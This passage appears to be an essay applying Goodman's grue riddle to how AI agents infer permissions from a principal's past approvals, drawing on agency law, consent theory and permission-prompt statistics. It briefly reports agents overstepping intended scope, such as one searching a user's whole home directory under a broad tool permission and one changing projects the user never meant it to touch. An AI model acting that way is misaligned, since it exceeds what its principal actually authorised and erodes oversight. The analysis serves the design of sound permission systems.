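# Goodman's projectibility problem and inferring permissions from past approvals

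## How one record of approvals fits many incompatible rules

In the theory of induction, the projectibility problem is how to tell which patterns in observed cases a reasoner may extend to unobserved ones. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave it its standard form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using an invented colour word, "grue". The same problem arises in inferring permissions from past approvals. After one person has approved some of the things another proposed to do for them, a new proposal may resemble the earlier ones in some respects and differ in others. Whether the old approvals cover it depends on which resemblances count.

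Most of the terms used here come from the law of agency. A principal is the person for whom someone acts and whose approval counts. An agent is the human or AI system that acts for the principal. The approval record lists the acts the agent has put to the principal and the principal's answer to each. A permission rule is a general statement of which kinds of act the principal permits, such as "any payment under €500". To project a rule is to extend it from the acts in the record to acts outside it. A rule, or a word in it, is projectible if the available evidence makes it fit to be extended in this way.

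### Why agents reuse old answers

Human agents have long reasoned from past approvals, and courts let them. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which summarizes American agency law, says that an agent has actual authority to act when the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the agent to do so. Earlier approvals can support such a belief, as they did in the Court of Appeals of Kentucky's *Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan* (1990). In 1986 the elders of a church hired one of its members, Bill Hogan, to paint the building. On earlier jobs the church had let him hire his brother Sam as a helper. This time the elders had chosen another man in case Hogan needed help, but nobody told Hogan that he had to use him. Hogan hired Sam, who fell from a ladder and broke his arm. The court held that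 Hogan had authority to hire his brother, so Sam counted as the church's employee and could claim compensation.

The court wrote that "the existence of prior similar practices" is among the most important factors. Applying that factor depends on what counts as similar. Sam, like the earlier hires, was helping with a job for the church, but the congregation had governed the church during the earlier jobs and a board of elders governed it by 1986. The judges did not need a general account of which similarities matter, because they had other grounds as well (one man could not paint the interior alone, and neither brother knew of the elders' plan).

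Hogan could also have asked. An agent that asked before every act would never have to project anything, but it would not be much help. The best current evidence comes from coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer and stop to request permission along the way. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use them and surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that the prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 22.4% of those who answered the questions on permissions refuse to give blanket permission and prefer a prompt each time.

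Frequent permission prompts also make users' answers worse. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. When Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session that included a prompt for a plainly dangerous command, only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The company published these numbers to recommend its own automated reviewer, and the testers might have taken more care with their own code. Those facts less easily explain the decline within a session, which is consistent with the survey by Salerno and colleagues, where a third of respondents said they had grown less careful about permission requests over time.

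Some users stop answering permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and their users' files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on a mode that approves everything to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to repeated prompting, which is to let a language model approve actions and leave the user little or no control.

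Reusing a user's past answers is a middle course between asking every time and never asking. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes earlier research on systems that either apply a past decision to a later request or predict the user's next choice from previous ones. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built a program that turns each answer into a rule for later requests, so the number of prompts falls as the session goes on. But each approval is given to one specific act, and before it can be reused, someone has to decide which details of that act the approval depended on.

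### Green and grue

Goodman starts from David Hume's argument that no amount of past regularity proves anything about the future. He accepts the argument but thinks it less damaging than it sounds, because, he argues, nobody can justify the rules of deductive logic from outside either. People accept those rules because the rules agree with the inferences they are willing to make, and they use the rules to correct particular inferences. Induction can be justified in the same way, provided that someone can say what its rules are.

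Goodman's invented word "grue" shows that the obvious rule, that a generalisation gains support from its instances, cannot be right as it stands. Under that rule, each green emerald supports "all emeralds are green", and a thousand of them support it well. Let *t* be some future time. An object is grue if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. An object doesn't have to change colour to be grue. A grue emerald that a jeweller examined last year is green and stays green, while one that is still in the ground at *t* is blue and always was.

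*Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) sets out the two arguments that result. Suppose that people have examined a thousand emeralds before *t* and found every one green. Every one of them is then grue too. One argument concludes that all emeralds are green because all thousand are green, and the other concludes that all emeralds are grue because all thousand are grue. Both arguments have true premises and rest on the same observations. Yet their conclusions conflict about emeralds first examined after *t*, which will be green if all emeralds are green and blue if all emeralds are grue. Each further green emerald examined before *t* adds an instance to both arguments.

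Nobody expects blue emeralds. Speaks points out that either the argument about green is as bad as the argument about grue, and induction is not rational at all, or there is some relevant difference between them. The riddle is to say what that difference is. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, describes it as a puzzle about people's inability to explain their own assumptions, as distinct from Hume's worry over whether predictions will come true. He reports that no solution has won wide acceptance in the seventy years since Goodman's book, and offers one of his own.

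Goodman gave more everyday examples of the same contrast. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have reason to think the next piece will, but if one man in a room is a third son, we have no reason to think the next man is, even if all of them happen to be. Both generalizations have the form "every A is a B", so their form doesn't explain why only the one about copper is supported by its instances.

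Most people's first reply is that grue is a cheat because its definition mentions a time. On this view good inductive arguments should keep to words like "green", which mention none. Goodman answered with a companion word. An object is bleen if someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is green. Write E for "someone examines it before *t*", and the definitions run:

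- grue = (E and green) or (not E and blue)
- bleen = (E and blue) or (not E and green)

Now take grue and bleen as the basic words and define the ordinary colours from them:

- green = (E and grue) or (not E and bleen)
- blue = (E and bleen) or (not E and grue)

Checking the two cases for green confirms these definitions. Among things examined before *t*, the grue ones are exactly the green ones, and among all other things, the bleen ones are exactly the green ones. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would therefore need a date to define "green", and could make the same complaint about that word.

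This symmetry argument is the new part of Goodman's riddle, since philosophers already knew that the future might not resemble the past. It threatens any attempt to separate good words from bad by the form of their definitions. Speaks distinguishes two readings of the complaint that "grue" refers to a time. If the complaint is about words that explicitly contain such a reference, it doesn't apply to "grue", which is a single word and contains no reference to a time. If it is about words that can be defined in terms that refer to a time, it applies to every word.

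The British philosopher Richard Swinburne proposed a better version of the complaint. A person can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but cannot tell whether it is grue without knowing whether *t* has passed. Swapping the definitions does not remove this difference, because it lies in how people test for the two properties. It may well explain part of what is wrong with grue. It is less useful for permissions, because an agent can read the date of a payment on an invoice as easily as the supplier's name. Unlike the colour of emeralds, permissions also often depend on dates, because budgets run out and offers expire.

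Goodman's own answer turned on entrenchment, meaning roughly how often people have projected a word in the past.

### Twelve payments

Suppose the owner of a firm has an agent that makes purchases for the firm. Between January and May, the agent asked the owner to approve twelve payments, and the owner approved them all. The payments ranged from €40 to €480, and every one went to a supplier on the firm's list.

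| Payments | Purchase | Terms | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | software | refundable | listed |
| 4 | goods | refundable | listed |
| 2 | software | non-refundable | listed |

In the first week of June, the agent finds software that the firm needs. It costs €450 and is refundable, but the supplier is not on the list. The owner has never approved or refused a payment to an unlisted supplier, and has never mentioned the subject.

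We can count the rules that agree with this record once we fix the features a rule may use. With four yes-or-no features (the supplier is listed, the amount is under €500, the purchase is software, the purchase is refundable), there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds of act. A rule permits or forbids each kind, so there are 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 possible rules. The twelve payments belong to only three kinds. A rule that fits the record must permit those three but can permit or forbid each of the other 13, which leaves 2<sup>13</sup> = 8,192 rules.

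The record contains no act of the same kind as the June purchase. If a rule fits the record, changing only its verdict on that kind of act therefore produces another rule that fits. The 8,192 rules that fit the record form pairs in this way, with one rule in each pair permitting the purchase and the other forbidding it, so 4,096 permit it and 4,096 forbid it.

That pairing works for any new act. Of the surviving rules, 4,096 permit a non-refundable €5,000 purchase of goods from an unknown supplier and 4,096 forbid it. An agent that gave each surviving rule equal weight would therefore put the chance of approval at one half for both the modest purchase and this reckless one. Most people would give the modest purchase a better chance because it differs from six approved payments in only one respect. They may be right, but their judgment gives some rules more weight than others, and those weights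 don't come from the list of approvals.

Even if the owner had approved a hundred payments of the same three kinds, 8,192 rules would still fit the record. An answer about a new kind would halve that number. If the owner approved the June purchase, 4,096 rules would remain, and for each of the 12 kinds still open, half of those rules would permit it and half would forbid it. Refusing a payment of a new kind would also halve the number, but this record contains no refusals, so even the rule that permits every payment still fits.

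Nobody takes most of these rules seriously. One of the 8,192 permits the three kinds in the record and expensive non-refundable goods from unlisted suppliers, and forbids everything else. A sensible agent would never consider this rule, yet it agrees with all the evidence. As in Goodman's emerald example, the reason for rejecting it must be something other than its fit with the evidence.

The count also depends on which features the agent uses, and those did not come from the record either. Suppose the agent adds a fifth feature, whether the payment takes place before 1 June. There are now 32 kinds of act. All twelve payments fell before that date, so the record still shows only three kinds, and 2<sup>29</sup> (536,870,912) rules fit it. Half of them permit the new purchase, as before. But the fifth feature also removes the little that the twelve approvals had established about the future.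 With four features, every rule that fit the record permitted another refundable software purchase under €500 from a listed supplier. Once the date is included, the same purchase in June is a kind of act the record does not show, and half of the rules that fit the record forbid it.

Each further feature that all twelve payments share doubles the number of kinds and roughly squares the number of rules. A sixth would bring the number of rules to 2<sup>61</sup>, more than two quintillion. Amounts alone allow infinitely many rules. "Under €500" was a convenient line, but limits of €481, €1,000 and €10,000 also fit the record. Scorzato notes that the same is true in science, where infinitely many models will fit the data however much people collect.

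The four features are not the obvious ones either. They leave out whether a purchase serves a task that the owner has asked for, yet in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% of respondents were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task they had set. The interviewees also judged the same permission differently depending on its scope and the setting in which the agent was working. Every working system has to select which features to use. The program that Li and colleagues built describes each request by where its data come from, where they go, how sensitive they are and what effects the action has, so nothing else can affect which requests it treats as alike.

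### Rules that switch and rules that reach too far

Five of the rules that fit the record are worth writing out. Each permits all twelve payments.

- The narrow rule permits payments under €500 to listed suppliers, provided that the purchase is software or is refundable.
- The listed-supplier rule permits any payment under €500 to a listed supplier.
- The small-payment rule permits any payment under €500, whoever the supplier is.
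- The any-payment rule permits every payment.
- The June-switch rule permits payments under €500 to listed suppliers before 1 June, and payments under €500 to unlisted suppliers from 1 June onwards.

They come apart over payments that the agent might make in June:

| Rule | €450, refundable software, unlisted supplier (the new act) | €450, refundable software, listed supplier | €100, non-refundable goods, listed supplier | €5,000, non-refundable goods, unlisted supplier |
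|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | forbids | permits | forbids | forbids |
| Listed-supplier | forbids | permits | permits | forbids |
| Small-payment | permits | permits | permits | forbids |
| Any-payment | permits | permits | permits | permits |
| June-switch | permits | forbids | forbids | forbids |

The June-switch rule is the counterpart of "all emeralds are grue". It is gerrymandered, meaning that it fits the record but changes what it permits at an arbitrary point beyond it. Rewording the rule can hide this change. We can call a payment grue-listed if it goes to a listed supplier before 1 June or to an unlisted supplier from 1 June onwards, and bleen-listed if it is the other way round. The June-switch rule then becomes "permit grue-listed payments under €500", which mentions no date. In the same vocabulary, the listed-supplier rule permits grue-listed payments under €500 until the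 end of May and bleen-listed ones under €500 afterwards. An agent that looked only at the wording would pick a different rule depending on the vocabulary it started with.

The switch is arbitrary because nothing about the owner or the firm gives a reason for it. If the owner had announced a new purchasing policy from 1 June, a rule that changed on that day might be right. The church in Kentucky had changed its form of government between Bill Hogan's earlier jobs and the last one, so "Hogan may choose his own helper while the congregation is in charge" would have made sense as a rule, though the Court of Appeals of Kentucky did not hold him to it. Judging either rule requires knowledge of the principal's affairs that no list of approvals contains.

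An over-broad rule uses ordinary terms and fits the record, but it permits more than the principal would accept. The any-payment rule is almost certainly over-broad, since few owners would let an agent spend without limit. Whether the small-payment rule is over-broad depends on why the owner keeps a list of suppliers. If she keeps it because new suppliers have cheated the firm before, the rule permits payments that she would refuse. If the list is only a convenience for the accounts department, the small-payment rule may describe her wishes correctly, and the listed-supplier rule is then too narrow. The agent cannot find out which is true by reading the rule more closely.

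In practice, people write over-broad rules for agents. A typical permission prompt offers to allow a tool once or always, and Li and colleagues describe what can follow from choosing "always". A user asks an agent to answer a customer's question and lets it search the sales folder for prices. Tired of prompts, the user allows the search tool permanently. Later the agent uses the same tool on the user's entire home directory, and the system allows it because the recorded permission covers the tool without limiting where it can search. "The agent may use the search tool" is a short, plain rule that fits every approval the user gave. Anthropic found similarly broad rules in its own users' settings. By June 2026, about half of those active on the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. The company counted 5% who allowed any command and another 43%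 with rules such as "any Python command", which are nearly as broad, since a Python program can do almost anything the user can.

Hardly anyone would write the June-switch rule into a settings file. People who share a language and a line of business habitually overlook such rules. A program that generalises from a record lacks this habit unless its designers or the data it learned from supplied it, so Goodman's problem matters even though his example is outlandish.

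A test that removes gerrymandered rules can leave over-broad ones. Removing every rule that contains an arbitrary switch still leaves both the listed-supplier rule and the small-payment rule. These are equally short and use equally familiar terms, but they give different results for the €450 purchase. The choice between them depends on why all twelve suppliers were on the list, and the record would be the same twelve lines whatever the reason. If the owner would not have approved any other suppliers, the pattern resembles the conductivity of copper. If the agent had never proposed any others, it resembles the fact that the men in Goodman's room were all third sons.

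## How much a single approval shows

Each line of an approval record gives an act and the principal's answer, but not the reason for the answer. An agent has to know what it can conclude from one approved payment before it looks for a rule that covers all twelve.

### One act under several descriptions

The largest of the twelve payments was €480 for refundable software from a listed supplier. The agent paid a supplier, spent €480, bought software and used the company card. These are four descriptions of the same act, and the owner may have approved it because of only one or two of the features they mention.

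Philosophers have studied this feature of acts mostly from the perspective of the person acting. In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who, by moving his arm up and down at a pump, pumps water, refills a house's supply and poisons the people who live there. On her account, he does something intentionally if a certain sense of the question "Why are you doing that?" applies to it. If he replies that he did not know he was poisoning anyone, the question does not apply to the poisoning, so he pumped intentionally but poisoned the people unintentionally. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who with one blow intentionally struck a man and unintentionally struck his father.

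Anscombe also considers a man who knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job of pumping. His answer gives no reason for poisoning anyone, so it isn't one of the answers by which she defines intentional action. She then asks whether people can settle what they intend just by stating it.

The same differences arise when one person approves another's act. If the owner did not notice that the software licence renews automatically every year, she approved the purchase but not the yearly charge. She may have noticed that the supplier was on the firm's list without caring about it, or she may have approved the purchase for that reason, but the record contains the same line in every case.

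In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the philosopher Donald Davidson describes someone who turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. On his account, turning on the light was intentional because the person wanted to do it, but alerting the burglar was not, because nobody wanted that. Davidson counted this as one action with several descriptions, while the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby prefers to say that the person did several different things. Their disagreement matters little for permissions, because an owner can agree to only some of the descriptions, or to only some of the things done.

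O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, argued that people always consent to some description of a proposal, and that their consent does not automatically extend to what the description implies, what the act causes or its more specific details. For example, a patient may agree to a genetic test without agreeing to receive bad news, if nobody explained what a positive result would mean. Philosophers call such attitudes referentially opaque because replacing one name for a thing with another name for the same thing can turn a true statement about the attitude into a false one. If the owner approved a payment to a software company without knowing that it belongs to a former business partner, it does not follow that she approved a payment to her former partner's company.

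Taken strictly, this argument means that approvals cover very little, because every payment has details that nobody lists, such as the hour it goes out. O'Neill accepts much of this and concludes that consent can justify rather little. Lillehammer, however, thinks in *Autonomy, consent and the "non-ideal" case* that we may sometimes read a person's consent as reaching beyond the descriptions they had in mind, and that reasonable norms of consent include shared expectations about when we may do so. These expectations also limit what a loose phrase can cover. If he lets a student take "some" of his books, the student may not take all of them, even though "some" is consistent with "all" in formal logic.

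American agency law addresses part of this problem by requiring disclosure. An agent who wants the principal's consent to something that would otherwise be disloyal, such as taking a benefit from a supplier, must reveal every fact that the agent knows or should know would affect the principal's judgment. According to the American Law Institute, the consent must also concern a specific act, or a specified type of act that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the work. A yearly charge would probably affect most owners' judgment, but the hour of payment would not. An agent can apply this test only if it knows what matters to the principal, and one that is still learning her preferences may not.

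Even an agent that discloses everything cannot be sure which part the principal read. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of those who answered the permissions questions check the file named in a request, while 25.2% focus on the command or the title. Approval from someone who looked only at the file name is weak evidence that they accept the command. One interviewee approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another. A second gave an agent access to an entire workspace while asking it to change one project, and the agent changed other projects as well. The agent stayed within the words of the permission, but the user had granted access so that it could change that one project.

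Considering which descriptions the owner had in mind helps exclude gerrymandered rules. She has never thought of a supplier as "grue-listed", so she cannot have approved a payment because it went to a grue-listed supplier. This helps less against over-broad rules, because she surely did have the ordinary description "spending the firm's money" in mind. An agent that treats her as having approved each payment under that description will infer the any-payment rule.

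### From one yes to a rule

After the owner's yes to the €480 payment, the agent might draw any of these conclusions:

- it may make this payment
- the owner holds some rule that permits payments like this one
- she would say yes to a similar payment next time

Her yes creates the permission for this payment, provided that the agent described it honestly. It is only evidence about any rule or future answer, and it may be poor evidence.

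Whether the owner has a rule is also a separate question from whether she will approve the next purchase. She may have no rule about software and decide each purchase on its merits, yet be very likely to approve the next one. Or she may have a settled rule in favour of listed suppliers and still refuse in June because the budget has run out. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents: the same authorisation may carry different weight from one day to the next, even for what looks like an identical task. Salerno and colleagues conclude from their interviews that a system should not treat repeated clicks on "allow" as enough evidence that the user wants it to make the same decision in future, because those clicks may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline.

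Courts have also wanted more than one instance before they infer a general permission. In 1935 John Holman, an insurance agent in Texarkana, told a wholesale company that its new collector was insured against theft from that day. About a week later the collector disappeared with the company's car and the money he had collected. Holman's written authority did not cover such promises, but he said he had been making them for ten years. In *Central Surety & Insurance Corporation v. O. & S. Wholesale Company, Inc* (Butler, 1937), the Supreme Court of Arkansas found for the insurer. The court accepted the rule that a principal who goes along with a series of acts indicates permission for similar ones. But the insurer's general agent had known of only one such promise, which Holman made after the disputed one and on behalf of a different insurer. One instance was "far from" a series, and the insurer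 could not have gone along with promises it had not heard of.

In *Brientnall v. Peters* (Drew, 1934), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania considered both the kind of past acts and their number. For about twelve years, a man named Hetrick had arranged mortgage loans for a lender and collected the interest. "In some cases" he had also collected repayments of the loans themselves, which the lender had accepted. The court thought "in some cases" was too vague to show that he had a general permission to collect repayments, since there might have been only two such cases, ten or twelve years apart. His long history of collecting interest did not make up for this, although interest and repayments are both money that borrowers owe a lender.

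The firm's record looks strong by these standards, since the owner knew of all twelve payments and they fell within five months. But they form a series both as payments to listed suppliers and as payments under €500, so the agent cannot tell from a rule about "similar acts" whether the June purchase belongs with them.

### Predicting a yes and having one

An agent with a long enough record of the owner's answers may become good at predicting them. Even if it were nearly certain that she would approve the June purchase, it would still have to decide whether that amounts to permission.

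The best case for saying that hypothetical consent can make an act permissible comes from medicine. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) begins with an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need a patient's consent, which she cannot give, but she surely would if she were awake, and that seems to make the treatment permissible. Doctors and relatives make many decisions for incapacitated patients in this way, which is called substituted judgment. Because relatives often struggle to guess what a patient would want, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes software that would predict it for the individual patient.

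For the firm, the argument would be that the owner's permission matters because it keeps the agent's actions in line with what she wants, and that accurately predicting what she wants does the same without interrupting her. Prediction might even work better than asking. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command that they would presumably have refused on reflection, so a good prediction of their considered wishes would have served them better than their actual answers.

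But consent is a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it. Enoch compares someone who would have consented to a runner who would have won a race under other conditions, and who does not get the medal. Lillehammer imagines his students raiding his bookshelf while he is away at a conference. He might well have agreed to lend them the books, but that does not make the raid legitimate. The hardest case for a predictor, which Enoch takes from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, is a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your borrowing it without asking. You can correctly predict that he would say yes, but taking the book still goes against his wishes, because he wants people to ask. An owner can easily feel the same way about people spending her firm's money without asking.

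Enoch thinks both sides are right about different things. People value consent partly because they want their lives to fit their deepest commitments, which he calls nonalienation, and partly because some decisions are theirs to make, which he calls sovereignty. When his daughter keeps the salt from him at dinner for the sake of his health, none of his deep commitments is at stake, but the decision is still his. An accurate prediction of someone's decision can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty, because the person has not actually made the decision. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, which reports a survey of German doctors, similarly concludes that using software to predict a patient's preferences does nothing for autonomy understood as sovereignty, but may help if autonomy means that decisions fit the patient's preferences.

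The transfusion case is persuasive because the patient cannot answer, and Enoch thinks that sovereignty no longer matters in the same way once someone is unconscious. The firm's owner is awake and can reply to a message. Although a predicted yes is a good reason to expect her to approve, it is a weak reason not to ask her. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* helps explain why better predictions would not change this. It separates the factual question in substituted judgment, what the person would have decided, from the moral claim that others should act on the answer. More data can improve the agent's answer to the factual question, but the moral claim needs a separate argument.

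The reasonable belief that agency law requires must rest on something the principal has communicated through words or conduct, so an agent cannot acquire authority merely by studying people like her. A prediction can end authority, however, because according to the American Law Institute, an agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer assent. *Contentment is not consent*, an article on the liberty of disabled people, finds a similar asymmetry between actual consent and actual refusal. A person's objection carries weight even if that person could not give valid consent, because refusing exercises no power over anyone's rights and only declines to let others exercise one.

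Some designers of AI agents nevertheless propose to turn predictions into permissions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that scores how likely a user is to share a piece of data and converts the score to "allow" or "deny" at a fixed threshold. Whether this respects the user depends mostly on whether she agreed to it beforehand. If she has agreed, for example, that the agent may act on its predictions for small purchases, she has given a real permission and the model only applies it. Without such an agreement, even an agent with an accurate model is in the same position as the students at the bookshelf.

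### How much evidence an approval provides

An approval is evidence that an act was acceptable only if the principal would have been less likely to approve a bad one. Call a request bad if the principal would refuse it after reading and understanding it, and acceptable otherwise. The standard measure of the evidence is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (chance of approval if the request is acceptable) / (chance of approval if the request is bad)

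After an approval, the odds that the request was acceptable are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A principal who approves everything has a ratio of 1, so her approvals leave the odds unchanged. They still give permission for the approved acts, in the sense that the agent asked and she agreed, but the agent learns nothing about her wishes from them.

Anthropic's August 2026 figures allow a rough estimate of how much a single approval shows. Users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. A careful user whose agent asked only for harmless things would also approve nearly everything, and Anthropic grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the rate alone does not show that users are careless. An estimate also needs the rate at which people approve bad requests, which Anthropic measured in an experiment with paid testers.

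The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused and the other 86.4% approved. Anthropic's automated reviewer, which also makes mistakes, blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger was detectable from the information available.

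If an acceptable request has a 97% chance of approval, the ratio is 0.97 / 0.864, or about 1.12. If an agent thought a request was equally likely to be acceptable or bad, one approval would raise the chance that it was acceptable from 50% to about 53%.

Several approvals of the same kind of act add up, because their ratios multiply if the answers are independent. If all twelve of the owner's payments were of one kind, which she either accepts or objects to, twelve approvals at this rate would give 1.12 multiplied by itself twelve times, or about 4. Even odds would become 4 to 1, an 80% chance that she accepts payments of that kind. The result depends heavily on how tired the person is:

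| Point in the session | Dangerous requests approved | Ratio for one approval | Ratio for twelve independent approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | about 83% | 1.17 | 6.5 |
| Average | 86.4% | 1.12 | 4.0 |
| After 50 or more prompts | about 95% | 1.02 | 1.3 |

The 97% approval rate comes from customers doing their own work, and the refusal rates come from paid testers in an artificial setting, so these numbers illustrate the method and do not measure any particular principal. The 97% also covers all prompts, including any bad ones the customers met. Correcting for that would make little difference, because even if people approved every acceptable request, the average ratio would rise only to 1 / 0.864, or about 1.16. The refusal rate for bad requests matters far more. An owner who refused 90% of them would have a ratio of 0.97 / 0.10, or 9.7, so one approval from her would be stronger evidence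 than twelve from the average tester. The firm's owner answered twelve requests in five months, so the fatigue of a long coding session is a poor model for her, but nobody has tested how often she would catch a bad request.

Assuming that the answers are independent also overstates what repeated approvals show. One person whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed stopped caring about requests because they looked similar to earlier ones, and a habit like that affects every later answer. In an extreme case, 13.6% of people would read everything and refuse every bad request, while the rest would approve whatever appeared. Twelve bad requests in a row would then get through as often as one does, 86.4% of the time, so twelve approvals could not give a ratio above 1.16, the maximum for a single approval.

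Refusals are more informative than approvals. On the same figures, people refuse 13.6% of bad requests and 3% of acceptable ones, so a refusal multiplies the odds that a request is bad by about 4.5. It would take about thirteen independent approvals to offset one refusal. The owner's record contains no refusals, so an agent relying on it has only the weaker evidence that approvals provide.

People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks about larger matters. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of single requests. One plausible reason is that a plan describes what the agent is trying to achieve, which is easier to judge than a line of code. An approved plan may therefore reveal more about what the user wants than an approved command. The 39% does not give a likelihood ratio, though, because Anthropic does not report planting bad plans to see whether users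 reject them, and users may reject an acceptable plan because they want a better one.

If the owner read carefully, her approvals would be much better evidence about the kinds of payment she has seen, but they still would not help the agent choose between the listed-supplier rule and the small-payment rule. A careful owner who held either rule would have approved every payment in the record, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1.

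## Choosing the rule whose terms are best established

Goodman answered his own riddle by looking at how people have used the words. People have made many predictions about green things and almost none about grue things. When two hypotheses fit the same evidence but disagree about the next case, he held that reasoners should keep the one whose words have the longer history of use. An agent can treat permission rules the same way. Firms have long sorted suppliers by whether they are on an approved list, and no firm sorts them by whether they are grue-listed, so the agent has more reason to adopt a rule about listed suppliers.

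### Goodman's test

The test applies to hypotheses of the form "every A is B" and begins by comparing each one with the evidence. A hypothesis is:

- supported if at least one examined A is B
- violated if at least one examined A is not B
- exhausted if no A remains unexamined, so that it predicts nothing new

Both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" pass this stage, since each has support, no violations and cases still to be examined. Entrenchment matters only when two such hypotheses conflict by making incompatible claims about some unexamined case. According to Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, a hypothesis of the form "all A are B" overrides its rival if either its A or its B is significantly better entrenched than the rival's and its other term is at least as well entrenched. Both emerald hypotheses have "emerald" as their A, and "green"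 is far better entrenched than "grue", so the green hypothesis overrides the grue one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives the three verdicts that follow from these definitions:

| Verdict | When a hypothesis receives it |
|---|---|
| Projectible | It is supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and other hypotheses override everything that conflicts with it |
| Unprojectible | It is unsupported, violated or exhausted, or another hypothesis overrides it |
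| Nonprojectible | It and a conflicting hypothesis are both supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and nothing overrides either |

The terms "unprojectible" and "nonprojectible" are easy to confuse. An unprojectible hypothesis has been ruled out, but a nonprojectible one may still be chosen if new evidence contradicts its rival.

Goodman measured a predicate's entrenchment by counting its past projections together with those of every other predicate that picks out the same things. Entrenchment therefore belongs to the class of things and only indirectly to the word. Translating "green" into French does not reduce its entrenchment, and an agent that renamed grue-listed suppliers "category A suppliers" would not make that class any more entrenched. Measuring entrenchment this way deals with rules that hide a switch inside a single word, which defeated any test that looked only at a rule's wording.

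According to Dorst, Goodman wanted to describe accurately the inductions people accept, and he thought it a mistake to ask for any further justification. He did not argue that well-entrenched words are more likely to match nature. Most philosophers do want a further justification, which is partly why few have taken his solution seriously. Its absence matters less for permissions. How people have used the word "green" has no effect on the colour of an emerald, but an owner who tells her agent what it may buy is using the same words and categories as everyone else in her business, so the history of those terms is some evidence of what she meant.

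### The test applied to the twelve payments

Each of the five rules set out earlier classifies every possible payment as permitted or forbidden, so each has the form "a payment is permitted if and only if it meets condition C".

1. All five have support, because each of the twelve payments meets every rule's condition and the owner approved it.
2. None is violated, because the owner refused nothing and approved nothing that any of the rules forbids.
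3. None is exhausted, because the firm will go on making payments after May.
4. Every pair conflicts, because any two of the rules disagree about at least one possible payment in June.
5. The listed-supplier rule overrides the June-switch rule, because people have based many rules on lists of suppliers and none on grue-listing.

The June-switch rule is therefore unprojectible, as it should be. It fails because it groups the listed suppliers of one period with the unlisted suppliers of another, and nobody has ever made rules about that group. Mentioning a date does not make it unprojectible, since firms have many well-established rules about dates.

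The test does not settle the choice between the listed-supplier rule and the small-payment rule. "Listed supplier" and "under €500" are both everyday terms in purchasing. One might turn out to have been used slightly more often, but one hypothesis overrides another only when the difference is marked. Neither rule overrides the other on the €450 purchase, so both are nonprojectible. Goodman advises waiting for further evidence in such cases. A gemmologist has to wait for the next emerald, but the agent can get its evidence by asking the owner about the purchase.

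Letting small differences in entrenchment decide between rules would make matters worse. People have made far more rules about payments in general than about payments under €500 to listed suppliers, and hardly any about purchases that are "software or refundable". A strict count could therefore let the any-payment rule override all the more careful ones. Adding a limit to a familiar term nearly always produces a less familiar class. An agent can sensibly use entrenchment to exclude outlandish terms, but if it also ranked ordinary terms this way, it would tend to choose the broadest.

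### How "everything is permitted" passes

People often state rules that only grant permission. "Payments to listed suppliers are permitted" leaves open whether payments to other suppliers are permitted. Two such rules, "all F are permitted" and "all G are permitted", cannot conflict, because both can be true at once. Neither can therefore override the other, and entrenchment gives no reason to choose between them.

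A granting rule has the form "every payment of this kind is permitted", and it can require, exclude or ignore each of the four features used earlier (listed supplier, under €500, software, refundable). That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 rules, of which 32 have at least one instance among the twelve payments. The owner has refused nothing, so none of the 32 is violated. They also do not conflict with one another, since none of them forbids anything. All 32 are therefore projectible as long as the agent considers only granting rules.

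Eight of these rules permit the €450 software purchase from the unlisted supplier. Three permit even a non-refundable €5,000 purchase of goods from an unknown supplier:

- "every payment is permitted", with twelve instances
- "every payment for goods is permitted", with four
- "every non-refundable payment is permitted", with two

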